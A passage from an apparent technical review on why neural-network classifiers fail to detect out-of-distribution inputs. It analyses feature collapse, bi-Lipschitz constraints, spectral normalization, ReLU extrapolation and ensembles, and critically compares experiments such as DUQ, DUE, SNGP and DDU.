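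Researchers usually try to enforce the condition with residual blocks, which add a learned change g(x) to their input and return x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times as much as x, with α below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. These factors multiply across blocks, so with α = 0.9 and 12 blocks, as in a 28-layer Wide ResNet (a residual network with many channels), the guaranteed L1 is 0.1^12, or 10^−12, and L2 is about 2,200. Two inputs 1,000 units apart could then have features a billionth of a unit apart without violating the guarantee.

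The true distortion is probably much milder than these products suggest, but computing it exactly is intractable in general. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, show how loose layer-by-layer control can be. They fitted the line y = 50x with networks that limit the overall slope. A limit of 50 should suffice, but a network with spectral normalization in each layer reached zero error only when the limit was about 100. They also point out that a residual network with α below 1 cannot represent y = −x, so the constraint reduces expressive power.

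Most uncertainty methods of this kind don't keep α below 1. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work typically set the limit on α between 3 and 6 because this worked better in practice. The argument gives no lower bound when α is above 1.

### Why the lower bound cannot hold for every image

The guarantee for residual blocks also assumes that the output has as many numbers as the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet that van Amersfoort and colleagues use reduces it to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from more dimensions to fewer is bi-Lipschitz:

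1. The lower bound makes f one-to-one, since two different inputs must have different features.
2. The upper bound makes f continuous.
3. Adding 2,432 zeros to the 640 features turns f into a continuous one-to-one map from 3,072 dimensions to 3,072 dimensions.
4. By Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain, the outputs of such a map fill a solid region, with room to move in every direction around each output.
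5. These outputs all lie in a flat 640-dimensional slice, where any step in the other 2,432 directions leaves the slice. This is a contradiction.

A continuous map from a plane to a line gives the same feature to some pair of opposite points on every circle. The feature at a point minus the feature at the opposite point changes sign halfway round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions, so every sphere in the space of CIFAR-10 images, whatever its size, has a pair of opposite points with the same 640 features.

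No training method, including spectral normalization, can remove these collisions. Some recent papers overlook this. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that spectral normalization makes the extractor bi-Lipschitz for all inputs. *probly* (2026) describes residual networks with spectral normalization as approximately bi-Lipschitz, which is defensible only for a limited set of inputs.

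Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the theorem does not rule out a bi-Lipschitz feature map on such a set. For example, the map f(x) = x1 collapses the plane, but it is bi-Lipschitz on the line x2 = 2·x1, where knowing x1 determines x2. Any finite collection of images can also be mapped to far fewer dimensions with its distances roughly preserved. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, some linear map to 640 dimensions changes the squared distance between every pair of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images by no more than 45%. A proof about all inputs therefore cannot settle which natural inputs have the same features, and that question remains open.

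### Pixel distance is a poor standard

A simple way to satisfy the lower bound is to append the raw input to the features, φ(x) = [f(x), x], which *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* offers as an alternative to a residual network. The copy of x keeps distances from shrinking, so L1 is at least 1. On CIFAR-10, φ(x) would have 3,712 dimensions, and a distance score computed from it would depend partly on the raw pixels.

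Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person. Suppose a handwritten 1 has a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Moving it two pixels sideways turns 40 pixels black and 40 white, so the pixel distance is √80, or about 8.9. Adding a bar 8 pixels long and 2 thick at the top makes it a 7 and changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. The 1 is therefore more than twice as far from its shifted copy as from the 7.

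A bi-Lipschitz extractor limits how far feature distances can depart from these input distances. Suppose the features of the 7 should be ten times as far from those of the 1 as the features of the shifted copy are. In feature space, the 7 can be at most 4·L2 from the 1, and the copy must be at least 8.9·L1 from it, so L2/L1 has to be at least 22. Bounds tight enough to prevent all collapse in pixel terms would therefore stop the network from learning that a shift doesn't matter.

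Liu and colleagues intend their definition to use a meaningful distance, and in 2020 they argued that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads the features to preserve one. Spectral normalization, however, works on Euclidean distance, which at the input is pixel distance. Surface distances like this can differ from meaningful ones, since noise changes many pixels but little meaning, whereas adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning. In 2022 they showed that bounds on surface distance still imply bounds on meaningful distance, but with looser constants. If shifting the 1 changes its meaning only a hundredth as much as its pixels, the upper constant for that pair grows a hundredfold. They expect data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, to give a stronger guarantee near the training data, because a person has chosen which changes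 the network should ignore.

### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that could explain why spectral normalization might still help. They treated an image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carry fine stripes and sharp edges. A convolutional layer that halves the width and height of an image is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second row and column.

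Discarding pixels erases fine patterns. If an image has alternating black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, keeping every second column leaves it all black or all white. Blurring it first gives an even grey. Patterns at less than half the highest frequency the original image can represent survive intact if a filter first removes the finer ones.

The theorem states that a residual block x + g(x) preserves distance between the low-frequency parts of two images, under certain conditions:

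1. The convolutions inside g multiply each frequency by its own factor, so with enough spectral normalization they shrink every difference.
2. The ReLU units multiply the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which spreads each frequency over others. If the difference between the two images is concentrated in the low frequencies, this spreading cannot increase the low-frequency part.
3. So g shrinks the low-frequency difference to at most α times its size, with α below 1, and x + g(x) keeps at least 1 − α of it.

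The condition in the second step must hold in every layer, not just for the input images. Smith and colleagues checked it on Wide ResNets trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It held for 66% of CIFAR-10 inputs. Inside those networks, the share ranged from 17% to 95%, depending on the layer and the strength of the constraint.

The theorem's conclusion held much more often than its condition. In the CIFAR-10 networks, g shrank low-frequency distances in every case checked, even without spectral normalization, so the constraint was not needed there. On MNIST, there were no violations with a limit below 1, but with limits of 3 or more, or no limit, the first block passed the check for only 55% to 69% of inputs. The check is also lenient, because a block that shrinks the distance by 0.1% passes even though the theorem then guarantees only that 0.1% of the distance survives.

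The argument also does not cover the features that a classifier uses. The last feature map of a standard Wide ResNet has 640 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 40,960 numbers, far more than the 3,072 in the image. The number falls below 3,072 only in the final step, which averages each channel over its 64 positions. Averaging keeps only the zero frequency, so if the theorem had to cover this step as well, it would preserve only differences in average colour.

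Smith and colleagues also searched deliberately for collisions, using an algorithm that starts from an image and takes random steps, removing from each step the part that would change how far the features have moved. On CIFAR-10 networks it found images at a pixel distance of 4.47 from the original whose features had moved by only 0.5 to 0.9. Low-frequency changes moved the features least, though they should have moved them most. In the most tightly constrained network, they moved the features by 0.63, compared with 0.90 for high-frequency changes. When the researchers inserted low-pass filters between the blocks, which enforces the condition in the second step, the search no longer found low-frequency collisions, but accuracy dropped considerably.

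The checks on natural images are more relevant to detection than these constructed pairs. They show that a CIFAR-10 network tends to keep broad differences between two CIFAR-10 images, at least up to its last feature map. But they compared images only within a single dataset, so they did not test whether the network keeps a CIFAR-10 image, such as a truck, apart from an image from another dataset, such as a house number.

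## Why the classifier can stay confident

The softmax probabilities depend only on the features z, so a photo of a house number with the same features as a photo of a truck gets the same confidence, whether that is 0.6 or 0.99. Two real inputs rarely have exactly the same features, but close features give nearly the same probabilities.

### Nearby features get similar confidence

With two classes, a and b, the confidence depends on the margin m, the difference between their logits. If m is positive, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Moving from features z to z′ changes the margin by (w_a − w_b)·(z − z′), where w_a and w_b are the rows of W for the two classes. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

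|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ ‖w_a − w_b‖ × ‖z − z′‖

Suppose a truck photo has a margin of 6, which gives a confidence of 0.9975. If ‖w_a − w_b‖ is 2 and the features of a photo of a house number are 0.5 away from the truck's, the margin can fall by at most 1, so the confidence for the house number is at least 0.9933. Its features would have to be at least 3 units away from the truck's for the confidence to drop to 0.5.

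With ten classes, the same bound applies to the margin over each of the other nine. If all nine margins are 6, the confidence is 0.978, and if they all fall to 5, it is still 0.943.

A density score may change much more over the same distance. If the features of training trucks have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the direction of the house number, a distance of 0.5 is ten standard deviations, and a Gaussian density is lower by a factor of e^50. So when an input's features nearly coincide with those of training data, the softmax output may barely differ, but other scores computed from z might still detect the input.

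### Collapse onto ambiguous features

Collapse can also produce low confidence. In the example with cats, dogs and ships, the features (0, 3) give logits of 3, 3 and −6, so cat and dog each have a probability of almost 0.5. If blurry pets in the training data have these features, a house number mapped to nearly the same features also gets a confidence of about 0.5. The low confidence is a warning, but the user could mistake the house number for a pet that is hard to identify, and its density score would be ordinary.

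Which familiar features an unfamiliar input lands on can differ between networks trained on the same data. This is one possible reason for the observation by Mukhoti and colleagues that the softmax entropy of clothing images can be low, high or in between, depending on the network. They also prove that some inconsistency is unavoidable whenever an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, detects unfamiliar inputs through disagreement. The measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network:

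disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose one network gives a shirt probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two digits, and another gives 0.01 and 0.99. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The disagreement is the difference, 0.64. For a truly ambiguous digit, both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, so the disagreement is zero. Disagreement therefore separates the shirt from the ambiguous digit, even though each network alone has lower entropy on the shirt. In general, if two inputs have the same average-prediction entropy and the ensemble disagrees more on one of them, at least one member must have lower entropy on that input.

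### Extrapolation in ReLU networks

High confidence can also arise when the features are far from those of every training input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction for networks built from ReLU units and linear layers. The proof follows an input x as a factor α multiplies all its values:

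1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region every unit is either on or off, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. These regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. The ray αx therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later.
3. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logits are αVx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed.
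4. The class with the largest entry in Vx gains on every other class in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1.

If the logits in the last region are 3α, α and 0, the confidence is 0.844 at α = 1, 0.980 at α = 2 and practically 1 at α = 10.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, since the difference between the logits of two classes with identical rows would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. The condition does exclude regions where the output is constant, for example because every unit in some layer outputs zero.

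The logits are Wz + b, with W and b fixed, so the difference between two of them can grow without limit only if z does. The theorem therefore describes extrapolation rather than collapse, but it does not specify how far out extrapolation begins. In the two-feature example with z = 4·x1, the input (1, 1000) is collapsed even though it is very far from the training data. Multiplying it by 10 gives (10, 10,000), whose logit of 40 is far outside the training range. In the exceptional direction (0, 1), the feature stays at zero however far the input moves.

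### Whether the theorem matters in practice

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to them. They tested the idea by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers clipped these values to the valid range, each of the four networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

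Real images of an unfamiliar kind produced a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. These averages cannot show whether the features of the house numbers overlapped with those of the CIFAR-10 images or lay elsewhere, but Pearce and colleagues judged overlap the more important cause of detection failures.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on images of house numbers to 0.26, but the average on CIFAR-100 images was still 0.76. The factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose to 45.3, so the networks still became highly confident far from the training data, but only at greater distances.

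Limits of this kind matter more when an input, such as time, has no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score from a scan and a date. It reports that predictions reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observations the model was given.

The theorem also depends on the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that it applies to ReLU networks and that its scope is often overstated. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization prevents confidence from approaching 1 in this way. It rescales each input's activations to a standard size, so the logits stay bounded. Batch normalization does not bound the logits,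 because it rescales with constants fixed during training.

Bounded logits can still produce a confidence of 0.9999. Layer normalization can itself cause feature collapse, because a network that applies it directly to the raw input gives x and 1000x the same features.

### The extension to ensembles

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to methods that average several networks, such as ensembles and dropout, which creates variants of one network by randomly switching off units. Ulmer and Cinà increased a single input value instead of scaling the whole input, and assumed that every logit responds to that value in the outermost region. Softmax confidence, the entropy of the average prediction, the variance between networks and the mutual information then all approach fixed values as that input value grows. A single network's confidence approaches 1 if its logits respond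 to the value at different rates.

The assumption fails for an extractor that keeps only x1, because its logits don't depend on x2, so the theorem does not cover this kind of collapse.

Uncertainty can level off at a high value. If half the members of an ensemble become certain of one class and half become certain of another, their disagreement settles at 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so the input would be easy to flag. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but whether detection fails depends on how much the members disagree.

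Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on two interlocking half-moons of points support this reading. A single network, a network with dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

### Repairs to the last layer

Several remedies leave the feature extractor unchanged and change only what the system computes from z. The table compares five scores on the cat example. The familiar cat has features (2, 1), and so does any input that has collapsed onto it. An extrapolated input has features (20, 10).

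| Score | Cat, or an input collapsed onto it | Extrapolated input | Flags extrapolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.999999998 | no |
| Softmax confidence, temperature 2 | 0.629 | 0.99995 | no |
| Energy score (higher means more familiar) | 3.17 | 30.00 | no |
| Probability of an extra class based on squared features | 0.0005 | 0.9999997 | yes |
| Variance of a Gaussian process on z | 0 | 1.00 | yes |

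Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. A larger T lowers every confidence, but at T = 100 the extrapolated input still has higher confidence (0.391) than the cat (0.339). However large T is, scaling the input far enough brings the confidence back towards 1.

Temperature scaling solves one numerical problem. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) notes that softmax confidence is sometimes exactly 1.0 on both training and out-of-distribution data. With 32-bit numbers, this happens at logit margins above about 17. A larger temperature T makes the confidences of such inputs distinguishable again.

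The energy score rises with the largest logit, so the extrapolated input scores as more familiar than the cat. The energy score works better when all the logits are very low. Logits of −97, −99 and −100 still give a confidence of 0.844, but their energy score is −96.8. Mukhoti and colleagues found little difference between entropy and energy for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, the AUROC was 0.944 with entropy and 0.946 with energy. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.894 with entropy and 0.889 with energy.

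A network can be given an extra class for "none of these", but if that class's logit is a linear function of z, a real class may still have the highest logit far from the data. Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, solves this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so the extra logit eventually exceeds them as the features grow.

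In the table, the extra logit is 0.1·z1² + 0.1·z2² − 5. If we multiply the cat's features by α, the cat logit is 3α and the extra logit is 0.5α² − 5, so "none of these" wins once α exceeds about 7.4. At α = 5, the network still classifies the input as a cat with a confidence of 0.999. The extra logit guarantees that "none of these" eventually wins as α grows, but not that it wins at any particular distance.

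Rashid and colleagues tested these approaches on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the FPR@95. The far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The realistic column averages the results on six OOD sets, two of which are noise.

| Method | Far-away noise | Realistic OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Energy score, after further training on OOD images | 100.0% | 15.6% |
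| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Feature density | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The 20% for the linear extra class has a standard error of 20 points over five runs, which is consistent with one run accepting all the noise and the other four accepting none. Squaring the features removed this failure but made no difference on the realistic sets. Both extra-class methods improved greatly on those sets because they were trained on 300,000 auxiliary OOD images. This training also changed f, so the improvement doesn't show that a new output layer can recover lost information.

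Feature density detected all the far-away noise without any OOD training. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting single-cell responses, relies on a theorem that explains this result. If the rows of the extractor's matrix in the outermost region are linearly independent and the density function is smooth enough, the feature density tends to zero as the input moves away in almost any direction. But the same score accepted 38% of the realistic images, so its success on inputs multiplied by 10,000 is little evidence that it can detect realistic inputs such as house numbers.

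A Gaussian process on z also detects extrapolation, but it does not detect collapse, as in the two-feature example. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used a different set of half-moons and found that a Gaussian process on an unconstrained network's features was certain even far from the data.

They also trained two versions of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10, using the VGG-19 architecture without constraints. One version classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. The other had an AUROC of 0.876 with almost the same accuracy. Each version trained its own feature extractor, so the gap may come from the features or from the output layer.

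No choice of T, kernel or extra-class weights would separate the collapsed input from the cat, because any score computed from z is the same for both. If only some OOD inputs collapse, a better score can still improve detection, up to the maximum AUROC that the feature overlap allows.

### Calibration on familiar data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 99% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.99 should be correct. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

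Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on familiar images. It labels 1,000 of them as trucks with a confidence of 0.99, and 990 are trucks. If we add 1,000 images of house numbers whose features have collapsed onto those of trucks, the network labels them as trucks with the same confidence. Now only 990 of its 2,000 predictions are correct, or 49.5%, though the network hasn't changed. Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the network, so a test on familiar images doesn't constrain how f treats unfamiliar ones.

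Mukhoti and colleagues report calibration error and out-of-distribution detection for the same networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a calibration error of 2.1 percentage points, but its softmax entropy detected ImageNet-O images with an AUROC of 0.514. ImageNet-O is an unusually hard test because its creators selected images of unknown classes that a ResNet-50 had mistaken for known ones. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a calibration error of 0.85 points and an AUROC of 0.894 on CIFAR-100. A well-calibrated network can therefore be either poor or fairly good at detecting unknown classes.

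### How ensembles can escape

Each member of an ensemble has its own feature extractor, so a house number may have the same features as a truck in one network but not in another. Even if it collapses in every network, it can still be detected if one network places it among the trucks and another among the birds, because their confident predictions then conflict, as in the shirt example. An ensemble score is certain not to distinguish two inputs only if every member gives them the same features.

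Combining five ResNet-18 networks does not remove all collisions. Together they produce 5 × 512 = 2,560 features, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, so some pairs of possible images must have identical features in all five networks. Six networks produce 3,072 features, so the dimension count no longer guarantees a collision.

Training affects whether the ensemble members disagree on inputs unlike the training data. In the two-feature example where x2 is always zero in training, if two members keep initial weights of 0.05 and −0.05 on x2, each is almost certain of a different class at (1, 1000), so the ensemble flags the input. With weight decay, both weights shrink to about zero and the members agree.

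Ensemble members can also agree for other reasons. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on two half-moons, leaving out weight decay to encourage variety. The ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. They attribute this to the data being so simple that all the members divided the plane with nearly the same diagonal line. The members' outputs depended on which side of the line a point was on, and hardly at all on its distance from the training data, so averaging them did not make the ensemble uncertain far from the data.

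On CIFAR-10, where there are more ways to fit the data, ensembles did better. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.906 with a single ResNet-18, 0.933 with five, 0.941 with ten and 0.942 with fifteen. The levelling off may mean that the members share most of the remaining errors. Mukhoti and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. Five networks raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.774 to 0.795 with the entropy of the average prediction, but reached only 0.770 with the mutual information.

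An ensemble of last layers takes less compute than an ensemble of full networks, but its members all share one extractor and any feature collapse in it. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) train many output layers on one frozen extractor and penalize them for giving similar outputs. With house numbers as the OOD set, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.892 when the output layers only had to have different weights. Because the extractor was frozen, the gain must come from information that z already contained. Gillis and colleagues describe feature collapse as a property of the extractor that varying the output layers cannot undo.

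*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that even graph networks trained separately from different starting weights computed nearly the same function. They still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that groups of networks disagree less with each other as the groups grow, because averaging reduces variance. The average of 64 independent networks has only a sixty-fourth of the variance of one. Disagreement also fell as networks became wider, perhaps because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. The same decline occurs in random forests, which have no learned features to collapse. An ensemble can therefore lose its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs even when each member's features still distinguish them.

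## Experiments that constrain the feature extractor

If a classifier fails to detect house numbers as OOD because its extractor f gives them the features of trucks, constraining f so that its features must change when the image changes should help the classifier detect more of them. Researchers test this by training one network with such a constraint and one without, then comparing how well they detect OOD images. An improvement is good evidence of feature collapse only if the networks are otherwise identical and the constraint actually stops f from merging inputs, and none of the best-known experiments meets both conditions.

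The experiments constrain the feature extractor with a gradient penalty or spectral normalization. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that depends on how quickly the network's output changes with the pixels. Spectral normalization scales down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch its input by more than a chosen factor. Researchers hope that in a network with residual connections, this normalization also limits shrinking, as the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition requires.

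### A gradient penalty in DUQ

For each class c, DUQ multiplies the features by a learned matrix W_c and compares the result with the class centre e_c:

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

Here d_c² is the average squared difference between the coordinates of W_c f(x) and those of e_c. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set σ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, so K_c is 0.61 when d_c is 0.1 and 0.01 when d_c is 0.3. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c, and if even the largest is small, it treats the input as unfamiliar.

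The gradient penalty applies to S, the sum of the K_c over all classes:

penalty = λ (‖∇S‖² − 1)²

∇S is the gradient of S with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows as the gradient gets longer or shorter. A one-sided version that penalizes only gradients longer than 1 does not prevent collapse, because a network with the same output for every input has a gradient of zero and therefore no penalty. The two-sided version gives that network a penalty of λ on every image.

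On the two half-moons dataset, DUQ without a penalty was certain in regions far from the data, and the one-sided penalty did not help. With the two-sided penalty, it was certain only near the training points. The results on images are less clear. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a three-layer convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Model | CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD | Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST as OOD |
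|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.906 | 0.843 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.861 | 0.948 |
| DUQ with two-sided penalty | 0.927 | 0.955 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.933 | 0.861 |

On CIFAR-10 the penalty added 0.066, but DUQ without it was 0.045 worse than an ordinary softmax network, so much of the gain only offset harm from DUQ's own loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that the loss pushes the network to map very different images to the same centre. Cross-entropy has no such class centres, so the 0.066 gain is weaker evidence about softmax classifiers than it appears. With the penalty, DUQ beat softmax by 0.021, with standard deviations across runs of 0.013 for DUQ and 0.007 for softmax. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

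On Fashion-MNIST, nearly all the improvement over softmax came from replacing the output layer and its loss. The penalty added 0.007 to the AUROC at its best strength, λ = 0.05, which is no more than the variation between runs. At λ = 0.5, the strength used for CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to 0.932, below the result without the penalty. Accuracy barely changed, so the drop was not simply due to worse classification.

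Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ without using the OOD set on which they reported results. For Fashion-MNIST, they used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters. For CIFAR-10, they chose the value at which uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. The gradient of S is one direction in a space of 3,072 pixel values, and a small step in any of the 3,071 perpendicular directions leaves S almost unchanged. In the two-feature example, a function S that rises by 1 for each unit of x1 and ignores x2 has the gradient (1, 0). It incurs no penalty, but it cannot distinguish (1, 1000) from (1, 0). Van Amersfoort and colleagues make the same general point and call their own explanation of the penalty speculative.

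They also tried constraining f more directly. Penalizing the gradient of the features themselves, estimated from random projections, worked on the half-moons but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets. A reversible extractor, which cannot merge two inputs, also worked on the half-moons. On images, they could not get both high accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it, and it needed an unreasonable amount of memory without downsampling. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is part of the reason these models work. This complicates a simple collapse account, because an extractor that preserves all the information in its input is not automatically a good basis for detection.

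### Spectral normalization in deep kernel learning

The chance-level result for deep kernel learning on a VGG-19 extractor comes from a larger 2021 comparison, which also tested constrained extractors. With the constraint, both versions of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL and GPDNN, did better than any other single network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the constrained GPDNN DUE. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

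| Output layer | Extractor | Spectral normalization | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | no | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | no | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| Softmax | Wide ResNet | no | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| SNGP | Wide ResNet | yes | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet | yes | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet | yes | 95.7% | 0.959 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues present the improvement from 0.498 to 0.959 as the effect of the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but the comparison also changes the architecture from VGG-19, which has no residual connections, to a Wide ResNet, which has them. An unconstrained Wide ResNet with an ordinary softmax layer reaches 0.932, which is 0.056 above the better VGG-19 model and only 0.026 below DUE.

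The table has no entry for a Gaussian process on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization, so it does not show how much of the remaining 0.026 comes from the constraint and how much from the output layer. SNGP's result suggests that the constraint alone does little, since SNGP has the constraint but its AUROC of 0.940 is within the standard errors (0.006 and 0.008) of the unconstrained softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit DUE's lead over SNGP to a better approximation of the Gaussian process, which is a change to the output layer. However, DUE also limits how far its batch normalization layers can stretch their inputs, and SNGP does not, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

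### Spectral normalization with an ordinary softmax classifier

The DDU experiments are the most relevant to softmax networks, because Mukhoti and colleagues keep the usual cross-entropy training and add spectral normalization. They also make two small changes to the network to make it more sensitive. When downsampling, the shortcut in a standard residual block uses only one pixel from every 2 by 2 patch, so they average all four instead. They also use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

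In the Dirty-MNIST comparison, feature density worked almost perfectly for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization and poorly for LeNet. A VGG-16 fell between them, with an AUROC of 0.890 for feature density. The networks differ in architecture as well as in the constraint, and the comparison has no ResNet-18 without spectral normalization. The AUROC of softmax entropy was about the same for all three networks, between 0.830 and 0.842, so whatever made the ResNet-18's features easier to separate did not make its probabilities more useful for this task.

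Mukhoti and colleagues later separated the two factors in an ablation, training VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet with and without spectral normalization, 25 times each. The table gives the AUROC of feature density.

| Training set and OOD set | VGG-16, without | VGG-16, with | Wide ResNet, without | Wide ResNet, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
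| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

Spectral normalization made almost no difference to VGG-16. This is expected in theory, because without residual connections the constraint limits only stretching. In the Wide ResNet, it helped by 0.018 on house numbers, by 0.050 in one other case, and by 0.005 or less in the remaining three. Changing the architecture from VGG-16 to the Wide ResNet, without any constraint, had a larger effect, adding between 0.038 and 0.118.

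Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections may account for most of the effect, by making the features sensitive to changes in the input. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy (93.6% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10). The ablation doesn't include a Wide ResNet with only the residual connections removed, which would be a cleaner test.

Both CIFAR-100 rows also show that spectral normalization can improve detection without restoring lost information to the features. On Tiny ImageNet, the constraint raised the AUROC of feature density from 0.781 to 0.831, but softmax entropy, which is also a function of z, had already reached 0.815 in the unconstrained network. The unconstrained features therefore already held the information needed for most of this gain, but the Gaussians did not capture it. On house numbers, feature density stayed at 0.875,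 while softmax entropy rose from 0.774 to 0.854. The unconstrained features again held enough information to separate the house numbers, and the constraint made the softmax probabilities reflect it better.

In several cases, the choice of density model matters more than the constraint. Mukhoti and colleagues compared a separate covariance matrix for each class with a single matrix shared by all classes, using the same kind of constrained Wide ResNet. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the separate matrices scored 0.913 and the shared matrix 0.829. The shared matrix did slightly better when the same network was tested on house numbers, at 0.984 against 0.979, and was better by 0.050 for a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers. A researcher who tried only one of these density models could easily mistake a poor fit for collapsed features.

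The output layer can waste information in the same way. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features from the extractor of a trained SNGP model. The AUROC rose from 0.940 to 0.965 for house numbers but fell from 0.911 to 0.900 for CIFAR-100 images. Both scores came from an extractor trained with the same constraint, so neither change shows whether the constraint prevented collapse.

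On ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set, DDU's feature density had an AUROC of 0.713 for ResNet-50 and 0.731 for a wider residual network, but only 0.543 for VGG-16. Softmax entropy was near chance for all three. The entropy of the average prediction from an ensemble of three VGG-16 networks did better than VGG-16's density score, with an AUROC of 0.587, whereas the density scores of both residual networks beat their ensembles by at least 0.08. This fits the idea that VGG-16's features are the reason its density score does poorly. This comparison, too, has no residual network without spectral normalization, so it can't measure the effect of the constraint itself.

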